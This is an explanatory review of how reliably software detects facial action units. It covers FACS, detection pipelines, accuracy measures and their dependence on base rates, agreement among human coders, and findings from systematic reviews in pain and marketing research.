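# How reliable automatic facial action coding is across people, recordings and emotions

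## Action units, coding software and measures of accuracy

Automatic facial action coding uses software to record which movements appear on a person's face, usually from video. Trained people have done this coding by hand since 1978, when the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a manual for describing any facial expression as a combination of visible movements. Researchers have used FACS to study smiles, pain, depression and deception.

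People often confuse how well this software detects facial movements with whether those movements show what a person feels. A program could detect every movement perfectly even if the movements did not show what the person felt.

### The Facial Action Coding System

The basic element of FACS is the action unit (AU), a numbered movement that one facial muscle or a small group of muscles produces. AU12, the lip corner puller, is the mouth movement in a smile. Ekman and Friesen built on an earlier scheme by the Swedish anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö, and in 2002 they revised the manual with Joseph Hager. In their survey *Automatic Analysis of Facial Actions*, Martinez, Valstar and colleagues (2017) count 32 action units in the revision, plus 14 "action descriptors" for such things as head position, gaze and jaw thrust. Other authors give different totals, depending on what they include.

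Observers have recorded more than 7,000 combinations of action units in everyday life. When two units affect different parts of the face, each usually looks the same as it does alone. When they affect the same part, one can hide the other, or the two can produce an appearance that neither has alone. A coder therefore can't always identify the units in a combination from how each looks alone, and a program that has learned each unit in isolation will have the same trouble.

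Coders grade the strength of a movement as A (trace), B (slight), C (marked), D (severe) or E (the most that the person's face can do). AU12B, for example, is a slight pull at the lip corners. The grades are ordinal, so the step from A to B need not equal the step from D to E. Coders can also mark when a movement begins, peaks and fades. Timing helps to separate posed expressions, which people make on instruction, from spontaneous ones. The same units occur in both, but the movements differ in duration, symmetry and how they follow one another.

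Most software covers only some of the action units in the manual. *Beyond the Fold* (Hinduja, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) lists the twelve that researchers most commonly test.

| Unit | Name | What an observer sees | Main muscle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU1 | Inner brow raiser | Inner ends of the eyebrows rise | Frontalis, middle part |
| AU2 | Outer brow raiser | Outer ends of the eyebrows rise | Frontalis, side part |
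| AU4 | Brow lowerer | Eyebrows drop and draw together | Corrugator and neighbours |
| AU6 | Cheek raiser | Cheeks lift, skin gathers around the eyes | Orbicularis oculi, outer ring |
| AU7 | Lid tightener | Eyelids tighten | Orbicularis oculi, lid part |
| AU10 | Upper lip raiser | Upper lip lifts | Levator labii superioris |
| AU12 | Lip corner puller | Lip corners move up and back | Zygomaticus major |
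| AU14 | Dimpler | Lip corners tighten inward | Buccinator |
| AU15 | Lip corner depressor | Lip corners turn down | Depressor anguli oris |
| AU17 | Chin raiser | Chin pushes upward | Mentalis |
| AU23 | Lip tightener | Lips tighten and narrow | Orbicularis oris |
| AU24 | Lip pressor | Lips press together | Orbicularis oris |

AU6 and AU7 come from two parts of one muscle, as do the adjacent movements AU23 and AU24. Such closely related movements are hard for both people and software to tell apart.

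FACS coding is what psychologists call sign judgement, in which the coder records only the movement. Message judgement assigns a meaning directly, such as "happy" or "angry". A FACS coder who sees a broad smile writes AU6 and AU12, and whether the smiler is happy, polite or embarrassed is a separate inference. That inference is difficult because different expressions share units. Martinez and colleagues list AU4 as typical of anger, fear, sadness and pain. They also list AU10, AU14, AU17, AU23 and AU24, five of the twelve units in the table, as typical of ordinary speech, so someone who shows several of these may simply be talking.

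The case for automation rests largely on the time that manual coding takes. According to the survey, a person needs over 100 hours of training to reach minimal competence, and then about an hour to score each minute of video. A study that films 100 people for ten minutes each would therefore need 1,000 hours of coding, or about 25 full-time weeks. Coding took even longer for *Smiling doctor, satisfied patient*, a study of medical students in consultations, where the coder spent roughly 20 hours on a single seven-minute recording. For this reason, the researchers had only the students' faces coded, not the patients'.

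### From video to scores

Nearly all coding software finds the face, then locates points on it, aligns it to a standard position, turns it into numbers and scores each unit from those numbers. In *FERA 2015*, Valstar, Almaev and colleagues (2015) published a deliberately simple example of such a system as the baseline for a public competition. Newer systems differ mainly in the later steps.

The program first has to find the face in each frame. The competition's baseline used the Viola–Jones detector, long the most popular choice, which is fast and works well on faces looking straight at the camera but tends to fail when the head turns. It also missed some faces in the noisier footage, and the organisers filled those frames with zeros to preserve the video's length. Other researchers drop such frames. Either choice affects the accuracy figure, and the lost frames are probably not a random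 sample, since people turn away, cover their mouths or throw back their heads at particular moments. The loss can be small in good conditions. Girard, Cohn and colleagues (2015), in *Spontaneous facial expression in unscripted social interactions can be measured automatically*, report that fewer than 6% of frames were codable by hand but not by software.

The program then locates landmarks, which are fixed places on the face such as the corners of the eyes and the tip of the nose. The baseline tracked 49 of them. Active appearance models, an older family of methods, fit a model of the whole face's shape and texture to the image. They can be very accurate on faces in the training data, but they have often done worse on other faces, and a poor starting guess can lead them to produce an entirely wrong shape. Smaller errors are harder to notice, because a lip corner placed a few pixels too high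 gives numbers that resemble those of a faint AU12.

Alignment removes differences in the head's position, apparent size and tilt. The baseline took points that no action unit moves, around the eye corners and the nose, found the two-dimensional transformation that best fitted them to an average face, and applied it to all 49 points. This can't fully undo a turn or a nod, because the nose, cheeks and chin lie at different depths, so some head movement stays in the data and can be mistaken for facial movement. Alignment also leaves much of the difference between one face and another. For example, a person whose mouth turns down at rest starts closer to AU15 than other people do, so some programs subtract each person's resting face.

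The aligned face then becomes a list of features. The geometric part of the baseline had 316 numbers per frame:

- 98 for the positions of the 49 points, across and down
- 98 for how far each point had moved since the previous frame
- 71 for distances and angles within the eye, brow and mouth regions
- 49 for the distance of each point from the centre of the stable points

A second set of features described skin texture. The program filtered the image for edges of different sizes and directions, divided it into a four-by-four grid and counted the patterns in each cell. Texture can reveal a furrow or bulge that doesn't move any landmark, but shadows and permanent wrinkles also change texture. Recent systems learn their features from examples. Hinduja and colleagues tested one that starts from ResNet50, a neural network already trained on general photographs, and adds a module for each action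 unit that learns which region of the face to weight most heavily. Such a network can find cues that an engineer would not have specified, but it can also learn accidental ones, such as a camera angle that happened to go with a certain expression in the training videos.

In the scoring step, a classifier turns the features into one number per unit, and a threshold turns that number into "present" or "absent". Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Programs that estimate intensity usually predict a value from 0 to 5, where 0 means absent and 1 to 5 stand for A to E. The classifier learns from frames labelled by human coders, so it also learns their mistakes and habits. Rare units are harder to learn because they supply few examples. The competition's organisers discarded part of the training data to bring present and absent frames closer to balance, which helps the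 classifier learn a rare unit but trains it on data where that unit is more common than in reality.

Some products finally translate the units into names of emotions or mental states. Noldus' *FaceReader and the Facial Action Coding System (FACS)*, a page by the company that sells the FaceReader program, links the combination of AU4 and AU7 to confusion. Every earlier error carries over into this step, and the rule may be wrong even when the program has detected both units correctly. The survey also lists both units for anger and for pain.

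### Measures of accuracy

Researchers test a detector by comparing its output with a human coder's, frame by frame. A frame is a true positive (TP) if both mark the action unit as present, and a true negative (TN) if both mark it as absent. It is a false positive (FP) if only the software marks the unit as present, and a false negative (FN) if only the human coder does. Recall, TP / (TP + FN), is the share of frames containing the unit in which the software detects it. Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of the software's detections that are correct.

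F1, the usual headline figure, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

*Infant AFAR*, which describes a detector for babies' faces, points out that F1 is the same quantity as "positive agreement" between two coders. Its formula doesn't include true negatives, so F1 depends heavily on the base rate, the share of frames in which the action unit is present.

If a detector catches 80% of the frames that contain a certain action unit and wrongly flags 10% of the frames that don't, its F1 score depends on how common the unit is. In a set of 1,000 frames with a base rate of 50%, 500 frames contain the unit. The detector catches 400 of them, misses 100 and raises 50 false alarms among the other 500, so F1 is 800 / 950, or about 0.84. At a base rate of 5%, only 50 frames contain the unit. The detector catches 40, misses 10 and raises 95 false alarms among the other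 950, so F1 falls to 80 / 185, or about 0.43.

| Measure | Base rate 50% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| Share of frames correct | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| AUC, from yes/no output | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The share of frames correct, which many papers call accuracy, rises slightly in the second column and is the most misleading of the six figures. At a base rate of 5%, a program that never flagged anything would be correct in 95% of frames. *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader* compared version 7 of this product with manual coding and found an accuracy of 0.90 but an F1 of 0.11 for AU14.

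The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four groups:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

This measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It gives credit for correct "absent" calls without letting them dominate the result, although it too drops when a unit is rare. Cohen's kappa, common in studies of human coders, similarly measures how far two coders agree beyond the chance agreement expected from how often each marks the unit overall.

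AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen frame with the action unit than to a randomly chosen frame without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. AUC does not depend on a threshold, or on the base rate, because it always compares one frame of each kind. Jeni, Cohn and De la Torre (2013), in *Facing Imbalanced Data*, tested several measures on skewed data, where one class far outnumbers the other. Skew lowered F1 and kappa, in many cases dramatically, but did not affect AUC. For that reason, *Assessing Automated Facial Action Unit Detection Systems*, which compared FaceReader with two academic programs, OpenFace and AFAR, reported AUC in the main text and F1 in an appendix.

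Because of this stability, AUC can mask poor performance, as Jeni and colleagues warned. In the example at a 5% base rate, AUC is still 0.85 even though 95 of the detector's 135 flags are wrong. AUC is useful for judging how well a program ranks frames, but researchers who intend to count the frames it flags need precision and recall at the threshold they use.

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) suits quantities with more than two values, such as intensity grades or the percentage of time that a person smiled. It compares the variation among the things scored with the disagreement between the scorers. For two scorers a common form is

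ICC = (B − E) / (B + E)

where B is the mean square between the items and E is the mean square left over once the items' own differences, and any constant offset between the scorers, are out of the way. If people differ widely in how much they smile and the scorers differ little about each person, ICC comes close to 1. It also follows that the same scorers will get a lower ICC on a group of people who all smile about equally.

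Researchers often use ICC to test summary agreement, where software and coder need to agree only on a total. Frame-level agreement is stricter. Suppose that in a one-minute video a coder marks a smile from second 10 to second 28, and the software marks it from second 14 to second 32. Both record 18 seconds of smiling, so their totals match, but they disagree about eight of the sixty seconds and the MCC is only 0.68. In real conversations, Girard and colleagues found a mean ICC of 0.89 for the share of time each unit was present, but a mean frame-by-frame MCC of 0.61. The ICC is relevant to a study of who smiles more, and the MCC to a study of whether one person's smile follows another's within half a second.

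### Five datasets and their base rates

A handful of coded video collections supply most of the training and test material in this field.

- BP4D shows 41 people aged 18 to 29 at Binghamton University doing eight tasks meant to provoke emotions, from amusement to physical pain.
- BP4D+ is a later collection of spontaneous emotion from an overlapping team, with other kinds of measurement alongside the video.
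- DISFA contains spontaneous expressions that coders graded for intensity.
- GFT, which Girard, Chu and colleagues (2017), in *Sayette Group Formation Task (GFT) Spontaneous Facial Expression Database*, describe, has 172,800 frames of 96 people in unscripted conversation, in groups of three.
- UNBC, in full the UNBC-McMaster archive, shows the faces of people with shoulder pain.

Hinduja and colleagues report the percentage of frames in which each action unit occurs in the five. A dash means the coders did not score the unit.

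| Unit | BP4D | BP4D+ | DISFA | GFT | UNBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU1 | 21.1 | 9.7 | 6.7 | 7.5 | – |
| AU2 | 17.1 | 8.2 | 5.6 | 10.5 | – |
| AU4 | 20.3 | 5.8 | 18.8 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| AU6 | 46.1 | 49.8 | 14.9 | 28.8 | 11.5 |
| AU7 | 54.9 | 66.3 | – | 36.9 | 7.0 |
| AU10 | 59.4 | 64.8 | – | 32.1 | 1.1 |
| AU12 | 56.2 | 57.9 | 23.5 | 26.4 | 14.2 |
| AU14 | 46.6 | 60.1 | – | 52.6 | – |
| AU15 | 16.9 | 10.7 | 6.0 | 7.9 | – |
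| AU17 | 34.3 | 13.0 | 9.9 | 25.4 | – |
| AU23 | 16.5 | 16.7 | – | 23.4 | – |
| AU24 | 15.1 | 3.9 | – | 11.6 | – |

These differences are large enough to make comparisons misleading. If the detector from the worked example, with its hit rate of 80% and false alarm rate of 10%, scored AU10, its F1 would be about 0.86 on BP4D+ and about 0.15 on UNBC. A reader who saw only those two scores would wrongly conclude that the detector was much less accurate on people in pain. The base rates in BP4D are probably also well above those in ordinary life, since its coders scored the 20 most expressive seconds of each task.

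F1 can also overstate a detector's accuracy when an action unit is common. AU14 is present in about 60% of BP4D+ frames, so a program that flagged every frame would get an F1 of 0.75. The ResNet50 detector that Hinduja and colleagues trained and tested within BP4D+ averaged an F1 of 0.82 on AU14, only 0.07 above that baseline, with an AUC of 0.81. On AU24, which is present in 4% of frames, the same kind of detector averaged an F1 of only 0.21 with an AUC of 0.87. Its F1 was almost four times higher on AU14 even though its AUC was slightly lower. Published F1 scores therefore mean little unless the base rate is also reported.

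### How well trained coders agree

All of these measures treat a human coder's record as the truth. But human coders disagree with one another, and the extent of their disagreement sets a reasonable standard for software.

Sayette, Cohn and colleagues (2001) reported the classic test of coder agreement on spontaneous behaviour in *A psychometric evaluation of the Facial Action Coding System*. Two certified coders independently scored video from three laboratory studies that had exposed people to smells, social stress and cues related to nicotine craving. Agreement was good to excellent overall for the occurrence, intensity and timing of individual units, and also for the combinations of units that researchers associate with particular emotions.

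Valstar and colleagues report that two coders independently scored about 11% of the original BP4D data and reached a mean MCC of 0.91, ranging from 0.81 for AU23 to 0.96 for AU2. For intensity, which coders graded for five units, the mean ICC was 0.85. In an extension of the dataset, with 20 new people and very similar procedures, the mean MCC was 0.79, and individual units ranged from 0.69 to 0.91. The organisers suggest that the lower agreement is partly explained by the addition of two coders and by a new threshold, which counted a unit as present from grade B upward instead of grade A. The threshold also affects how software is scored, because detecting a trace of a smile is correct under the original rule but a false alarm under the new one.

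These numbers come from favourable material, because the competition used the liveliest footage available and only units that were frequent and on which coders agreed well enough. Agreement between coders tends to be lower elsewhere. In *Naturalistic Emotion Decoding From Facial Action Sets*, coders had a mean frame-by-frame kappa of 0.66, but between 0.21 and 0.40 for AU20, the lip stretcher. In *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease*, two certified coders had a mean kappa of 0.74 and a mean ICC of 0.84, but only after they had settled AU14 by discussion because they could not reach acceptable agreement on it independently. FaceReader 7 had an F1 of 0.11 on AU14, which may be partly because the movement itself is hard to code.

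Still photographs aren't necessarily easier to code. Three certified coders scored 604 pictures of actors for *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, and the median agreement between pairs of coders was 0.71. The researchers chose human coders because the range of ages and head angles made it hard to get reliable results from software. Percentages of agreement need more caution than any of these figures because they make no allowance for chance. *Smiling doctor, satisfied patient* reports 90.5% agreement between codes, which can't be compared directly with a kappa of 0.74.

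A fair standard for software therefore depends on the action unit and the footage. An MCC of 0.75 against a single coder would be close to what a second trained coder achieved on the extended BP4D recordings, but well below what one achieved on the original recordings. A program trained on one team's labels also learns that team's threshold between a trace of movement and none, so it will score lower against another team's labels even if it measures the face equally well.

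## What published reviews conclude about accuracy

No meta-analysis appears to have combined tests of automatic action unit coding into one estimate of accuracy. The closest thing is a pooled estimate for pain, which has serious weaknesses. The other evidence is spread over reviews of computer-vision methods, pain assessment, consumer research and marketing. These reviews were written for different purposes, and some barely cover accuracy.

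### Basic emotions and action units in 2017

In a 2017 review of action unit coding from ordinary two-dimensional video, Martinez and colleagues wrote that the field regarded recognition of the six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise) as "a solved problem", but that action unit coding was still unsolved. Action unit coding is harder because a program has to distinguish 32 units instead of six emotions, the patterns are subtler, and the units differ less from one another. Examples of the six emotions are also easier to collect.

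The survey's reference for the word "solved" concerns a 2011 competition whose recordings showed ten people acting, so the word covers less than it seems to. The survey also warns that the way people show an emotion varies from person to person and from one situation to another. A program could therefore name typical acted expressions correctly and still misjudge people in daily life.

Martinez and colleagues listed many remaining problems. Programs could not yet handle unconstrained recordings, in which people turn their heads, cover their faces, talk and move in and out of the light. Because each action unit changes only a small area, covering even part of the face can hide the evidence for it. Faint movements were hard to detect, as were units that occur together, because there are too many combinations to treat as separate classes and most are too rare in the data to learn. Measuring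 intensity and timing remained unsolved. Differences between faces are often larger than the changes an expression makes to one face, and the databases contained few people, so they favoured models that adapt to each person.

In FERA 2017, a later round of the same competition that varied the angle of the head, the best entrant reached an F1 of 0.574 for detecting action units, against 0.452 for the organisers' baseline. The best ICC for intensity was 0.445. Martinez and colleagues declined to rank systems across the wider literature because researchers had trained and tested them in such different ways. They suggested that future benchmarks include tests across databases.

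### The 2026 review of deep learning

Nearly all of the problems on that list remain. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues, 2026) lists head angle, covered faces, lighting, faint movements, scarce labels, disagreement between annotators and differences between individuals as current problems. The supply of recordings has improved. Aff-Wild2, for example, has 564 videos of 455 people outside the laboratory, with some action unit labels. EmotioNet has about a million images, but software produced most of its action unit labels and people labelled only a smaller subset.

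Georgiou and colleagues searched five databases and analysed 167 studies of deep learning (many-layered neural networks), more than half of them from 2023 or later. They call the review systematic because they applied the same written criteria throughout, but they favoured much-cited work, did not count the records they rejected and did not grade the quality of the studies. They also accepted the published scores as reported. The review covers what a face displays, which they distinguish from the person's internal state.

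Recognizing basic emotions no longer looks like a solved problem in this review. The best accuracy on two laboratory video collections is 92.5%, but on two large collections of everyday clips it is 53% and 58%, although these use a slightly different measure and one has 11 categories. On AffectNet, a collection of web photographs, the best programs reach about 68%. Two annotators who labelled the same AffectNet images agreed on only 60.7% of them, so Georgiou and colleagues suspect that unreliable labels, as well as weak programs, lower the scores.

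Action units were the main task in only 10 of the 167 studies, compared with 104 for emotion categories. The review lists seven action unit detectors with their average F1 scores on the two standard collections.

| Detector | Year | BP4D, 12 units | DISFA, 8 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRML | 2016 | 0.483 | 0.267 |
| EAC-Net | 2018 | 0.559 | 0.485 |
| JAA-Net | 2018 | 0.600 | 0.560 |
| ARL | 2019 | 0.611 | 0.587 |
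| MAL | 2021 | 0.622 | 0.580 |
| ME-GraphAU | 2022 | 0.647 | 0.631 |
| LibreFace | 2024 | 0.620 | – |

Higher scores may exist, given the preference for much-cited work, but even the best of these is only a modest improvement on a trivial rule. A program that marked all twelve units as present in every frame would average an F1 of about 0.48 at the BP4D base rates given earlier, which is what DRML scored. Scores have risen since then, partly through modelling how units occur together. In ME-GraphAU, adding this to a standard network raised F1 on BP4D from 0.591 to 0.647.

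All of the action unit scores come from models trained and tested on the same collection. Across all tasks, this is true of 184 of the 185 values in the review's main comparisons, nine years after Martinez and colleagues suggested cross-database tests. Georgiou and colleagues put the cross-dataset results they could find in a separate table, and none of them concerns action unit detection. For emotion categories, accuracy fell substantially when the training and test collections differed. One model's accuracy on a photograph collection called RAF-DB was 92.2% when it had trained on that collection and 76.2% when it had trained on another, AffectNet. Its accuracy on AffectNet was 66.4% when it had trained on AffectNet and 47.6% when it had trained on RAF-DB.

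Georgiou and colleagues found that laboratory datasets draw on narrow groups of participants (DISFA has only 27 people) and that web datasets have the same imbalances as their sources. They expect models trained mainly on Western adults in laboratories to do worse on other groups, but few of the benchmarks they reviewed measure this.

### Pain

*Artificial intelligence for pain assessment via facial expression recognition (2015–2025)* (Cascella, Esposito and colleagues, 2025) covers 25 peer-reviewed studies of adults, selected from 79 records. The participants included healthy volunteers in experiments with cold or heat, surgical patients, people in intensive care, people with cancer and older people with dementia. Samples ranged from fewer than 30 people to more than 500.

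Accuracy in these studies ranged from about 70% to over 90%, and was higher for deep learning and for systems that combined the face with speech or bodily signals. Cascella and colleagues judged the risk of bias to be moderate overall, with frequent concerns about small datasets and a lack of external validation (testing on data from outside the original study). They did not pool the results because the datasets, methods and outcome measures differed too much. The "moderate" rating deserves some caution, since their main assessment tool was designed for randomised trials and most of the 25 studies were experiments or feasibility studies. One network in their table distinguished pain from no pain with 98.8% accuracy on the UNBC recordings, but with only 78% accuracy in a cross-dataset test on BioVid, another pain collection.

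Huo, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Application of AI in Multilevel Pain Assessment Using Facial Images*, screened 5,653 titles and abstracts and included 45 reports on programs that grade pain at several levels. They pooled the results of eight models from six studies. The pooled sensitivity, also called recall, was 98% (95% confidence interval 96% to 99%). Specificity, the share of negative cases that a program correctly leaves unflagged, was also 98%, and the AUC was 0.99.

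These numbers are close to perfect, but they measure agreement with the Prkachin and Solomon pain intensity score (PSPI), not with what patients felt. The PSPI is calculated from FACS coding. It adds the strength of AU4, the stronger of AU6 and AU7, the stronger of AU9 (the nose wrinkler) and AU10, and one point for closed eyes, for a total from 0 to 16. Because the score combines a few action units, the estimate is relevant to action unit coding but doesn't measure how well the programs detected any single unit.

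The estimate also comes from a small and unusual part of the literature, because only studies with enough published detail to reconstruct the counts of correct and incorrect decisions could enter the calculation. Across all 45 reports, accuracy ranged from 27% to 99%, and ICC from 0.19 to 0.83. Only three reports included external validation, and all 45 had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. The UNBC recordings were used in 33 reports, so most reports tested programs on the same people.

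One entry in the review shows how much the test procedure can affect the scores. Hammal and Cohn's 2012 program had an F1 of 0.96 when they split the UNBC data into five parts and tested on each in turn. When they left out one person at a time, its F1 was 0.67 and its ICC fell from 0.85 to 0.55, probably because an ordinary five-way split puts frames of the same person in both the training and the test data. Huo and colleagues nevertheless rated both procedures as having a low risk of bias. The pooled 98% is therefore a poor guide to how well these programs would work on new patients in a hospital.

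Cascella and colleagues left out children, but another systematic review, *Identification of technology-based models and efficacy of digital-based pain facial expression assessment*, covers them. It includes PainChek Infant, a phone app that was about 91% accurate during immunisations. Another study, of children after surgery, combined face video with a measure of skin conductance and identified clinically significant pain with 100% sensitivity and 82% specificity. The combination did substantially better than either source alone.

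### Consumer and marketing research

In consumer research, many researchers inferred emotions from facial expressions without checking the result. *The Facial Action Coding System for Characterization of Human Affective Response* (Clark, Kessinger and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 55 studies, selected from 1,935 records, that used FACS to gauge emotional reactions to products, including films. It excluded studies of people with neurological, psychiatric or eating disorders. In 53% of the studies, the researchers did not compare the emotion they inferred from FACS with any other measure, such as the participants' own ratings. Most of the others used a measure of the experience as a whole, which can't confirm a moment-by-moment record.

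Fifteen of the 55 studies used automatic coding. The researchers described the system as trained and validated in 11 of these and made no such statement in the other four. A statement like this is weaker evidence than a test on the study's own participants. Clark and colleagues noted that an early version of FaceReader detected action units with an average accuracy of 86%. If a program scored ten units at that rate and its errors were independent, it would get all ten right for only about 22% of faces.

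*Automated emotion recognition in marketing research* (Bohorquez Camacho, Lichters and Amor, 2025) describes what researchers found with each emotion recognition program but doesn't compare the programs' accuracy. It covers 17 studies, nearly all from highly ranked marketing journals, selected from 2,173 records dated 2019 to 2024. Only six measured consumers' reactions. The other 11 scored faces in marketing material such as advertisements, sales pitches and fundraising pages.

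Some of those findings depend heavily on accuracy. In one study of crowdfunding videos, funding was highest when the entrepreneur showed peak joy for about 2.5 seconds, a result that requires correct timing as well as correct labels. Five of the 17 studies used Microsoft's face-analysis service. Bohorquez Camacho and colleagues report that Microsoft withdrew it in 2023 over concerns about accuracy and discrimination. They also excluded one study because its validation of the program had failed. That is sensible for a review of marketing findings, but the remaining 17 studies can't be used to estimate how often such programs fail.

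### Why pooling is difficult

Researchers often measure different things, even when they test the same product, so an average of the following results would have no clear meaning. *More than just smiling*, a study of positive emotions, compared FaceReader with manual coding and kept only the 10 of 25 action units with an F1 of at least 0.65. The earlier validation of FaceReader 7 reported correlations for 20 units on posed faces. *Automated facial expression measurement in a longitudinal sample of 4- and 8-month-olds* tested the version for babies and reported an AUC of 0.81 for telling positive expressions from all others, with one decision per video. *Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding* compared automated coding with the electrical activity of facial muscles rather than a human coder's record.

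Converting all results to one measure would require numbers that papers often leave out, because detectors that make different errors can have the same F1 score. For example, on 1,000 frames, 200 of which contain the action unit, a detector that finds 130 of the 200 and raises 70 false alarms has an F1 of 0.65, as does one that finds 180 and raises 173 false alarms.

| | First detector | Second detector |
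|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 65% | 90% |
| Specificity | 91% | 78% |
| Precision | 65% | 51% |
| F1 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

A meta-analyst who knew only the F1 and the base rate could not tell these two apart, and differences in base rate make the problem worse. Frames also aren't independent observations, since a video of one person may supply thousands of them. An analysis that treated each frame as a separate case would report far too narrow a margin of error. So would an analysis that treated ten papers on the BP4D dataset as ten separate samples of people.

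Georgiou and colleagues call a meta-analysis of the results they gathered impossible, and that seems right for the literature as it stands. If researchers published the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives for each action unit and each person, others could pool comparable results, such as those for AU12 in spontaneous video measured against human coders.

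### Agreement and disagreement among the reviewers

The reviews agree most firmly that there has been little testing on outside data, as Georgiou and colleagues, Huo and colleagues, and Cascella and colleagues all found. Reviewers from Martinez and colleagues onwards also commonly complain that data is scarce or unrepresentative. No review covered here supports a general accuracy figure for action units in people and settings new to the software.

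The reviewers differ in how encouraging they find the results. Both groups that reviewed work on pain call the performance promising, and Bohorquez Camacho and colleagues write of "transformative potential". Georgiou and colleagues think tests across collections would now be more informative than further gains on the usual benchmarks. Cross, Acevedo and Hunter (2023), in *A Critique of Automated Approaches to Code Facial Expressions*, think these programs are an excellent way to collect data on facial expressions, as long as researchers recognise the programs' limits and consider recording other signs of emotion, such as body language.

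The reviewers also disagree about what an accurate score would mean, and the 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues is central to that dispute. Huo and colleagues take both positions within one quality assessment. They had few concerns about the images in the studies they reviewed because they thought the images properly represented the feeling of pain. But they marked down the studies that relied on the PSPI because, they said, nobody had clinically validated it as a measure of an individual's pain.

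## The case that software can replace trained coders

Some researchers think that software can already do most of the work of trained coders. They argue that it is much faster, applies the same criteria to every face, and is accurate enough for most studies, though they don't claim that it matches a good coder on every frame. Girard and colleagues concluded from their 2015 study of unscripted conversation that automatic coding had "progressed sufficiently to be applied to observational research" in emotion and related fields.

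### Speed and repeatability

Software can code faces much faster than trained coders. In *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*, two certified coders took 80 to 120 minutes per participant to grade eight still pictures, or about 133 hours for 80 people (the paper gives 13.3, apparently a misplaced decimal point). FaceReader 7 processed 480 whole video clips of the same people in about 90 minutes on a laptop.

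This speed makes much larger studies possible. Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller (2024), in *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, examined video calls of 1,315 people. If each person's recording lasted ten minutes, coding them by hand at an hour per minute of video would take over 13,000 hours, or more than six years of full-time work. *Facially Expressive People are More Popular in Newly Formed Groups* (2026) reports that earlier researchers measured expressiveness almost entirely through questionnaires and other people's impressions. For many studies, then, researchers without software would realistically use a questionnaire rather than a certified coder.

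Software also gives the same output each time it processes the same file, while people tire and their criteria can drift over a long project. But a program that miscodes someone's brow will repeat the error every time. The consistency also ends when the manufacturer changes the program. Different versions are trained on different data, so upgrading halfway through a study is like changing coders.

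### From posed displays to conversation

The evidence that software agrees with trained coders goes back to the 1990s. *Automated face analysis by feature point tracking has high concurrent validity* (Cohn, Zlochower and colleagues, 1999) compared a program with manual coding of 100 students, who performed 23 facial displays that an experimenter had described and modelled. A person marked 37 points on the first frame of each clip. The program followed each point by finding where the small patch of image around it had moved in the next frame. A statistical classifier then picked the action unit, or combination of units, that best fitted the points' movements.

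On samples it had not been trained on, the program agreed with manual coding for 91% of brow movements, 88% of eye movements and 81% of mouth movements. The kappas were 0.87, 0.82 and 0.79, close to the 0.86 between two human coders. The program also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as confusing the combination of AU1 and AU4 with AU4 alone.

This task was much easier than coding ordinary video. Every sample contained one of the movements under test, so the program never had to recognise a face at rest and only had to choose among a few candidates (three for the brows).

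Spontaneous behaviour was harder for the software to code. *A Comparative Study of Alternative FACS Coding Algorithms*, a 2002 technical report by Cohn, Kanade and colleagues, tested a later version of the system on footage of young men being interrogated about a mock theft. It distinguished blinks from other footage without error, but classified only 57% of brow movements correctly, with a kappa of 0.33. Many of these movements shifted the brow by less than two pixels. Human coders had trouble with brow movements too, with two teams agreeing on 77% of brow raises and only 52% of brow lowerings. The researchers tested the program only on movements where the teams agreed.

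By 2015 the results were much better. Girard and colleagues studied 80 people, 47% of them women and 15% non-white, who had unscripted conversations in groups of three strangers. The participants spoke, turned their heads and sometimes covered their faces. Coders scored 25 action units by hand, and the software scored the 12 that were present more than 3% of the time. Agreement between the software and the coders averaged an ICC of 0.89 for the share of time each unit was present, and an MCC of 0.61 frame by frame. With few exceptions, detection differed little by gender, ethnicity, head pose or image brightness.

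Trained coders also disagree with each other on this kind of material, so an MCC of 0.61 may be less modest than it looks. The coders in *Naturalistic Emotion Decoding From Facial Action Sets* had a mean frame-by-frame kappa of 0.66. The comparison is rough, because the footage differed and kappa and MCC are slightly different measures, but it suggests that a second coder would also have disagreed with the first in some of the places where the software did.

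Fifteen per cent of the study's 80 people is only 12, too few to rule out a moderate difference between ethnic groups. The averages also leave out the 13 rarer action units, which would still need a human coder.

The team probably trained the detectors on other people in the same set of recordings, as it did for GFT, its 2017 database of similar conversations. For GFT, Girard and colleagues used 60 of the participants for training, 18 for tuning and 18 for testing, and divided the groups so that the action units were about equally common in each. The people in the test were therefore new to the software, but the room, cameras and coding team were the same as in training. If the team trained the 2015 detectors in the same way, an ICC of 0.89 shows what software can do after a team has coded much of its own footage by hand. A ready-made program may well do worse on another laboratory's video.

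### Why totals agree better than frames

The gap between 0.89 and 0.61 arises because mistakes in opposite directions cancel in a total. Suppose an action unit is present in 200 of 1,000 frames, and the software flags 210 frames, 140 of them correctly.

| | Software: present | Software: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder: present | 140 | 60 | 200 |
| Coder: absent | 70 | 730 | 800 |
| Total | 210 | 790 | 1,000 |

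The software detects the unit in 21% of frames and the coder in 20%. Yet the software missed 60 frames and raised 70 false alarms, so the MCC is only about 0.60. The error in the total is the difference between false alarms and misses, here ten frames. If false alarms and misses both doubled, the total would be off by only 20 frames, even though 260 frames would be wrong.

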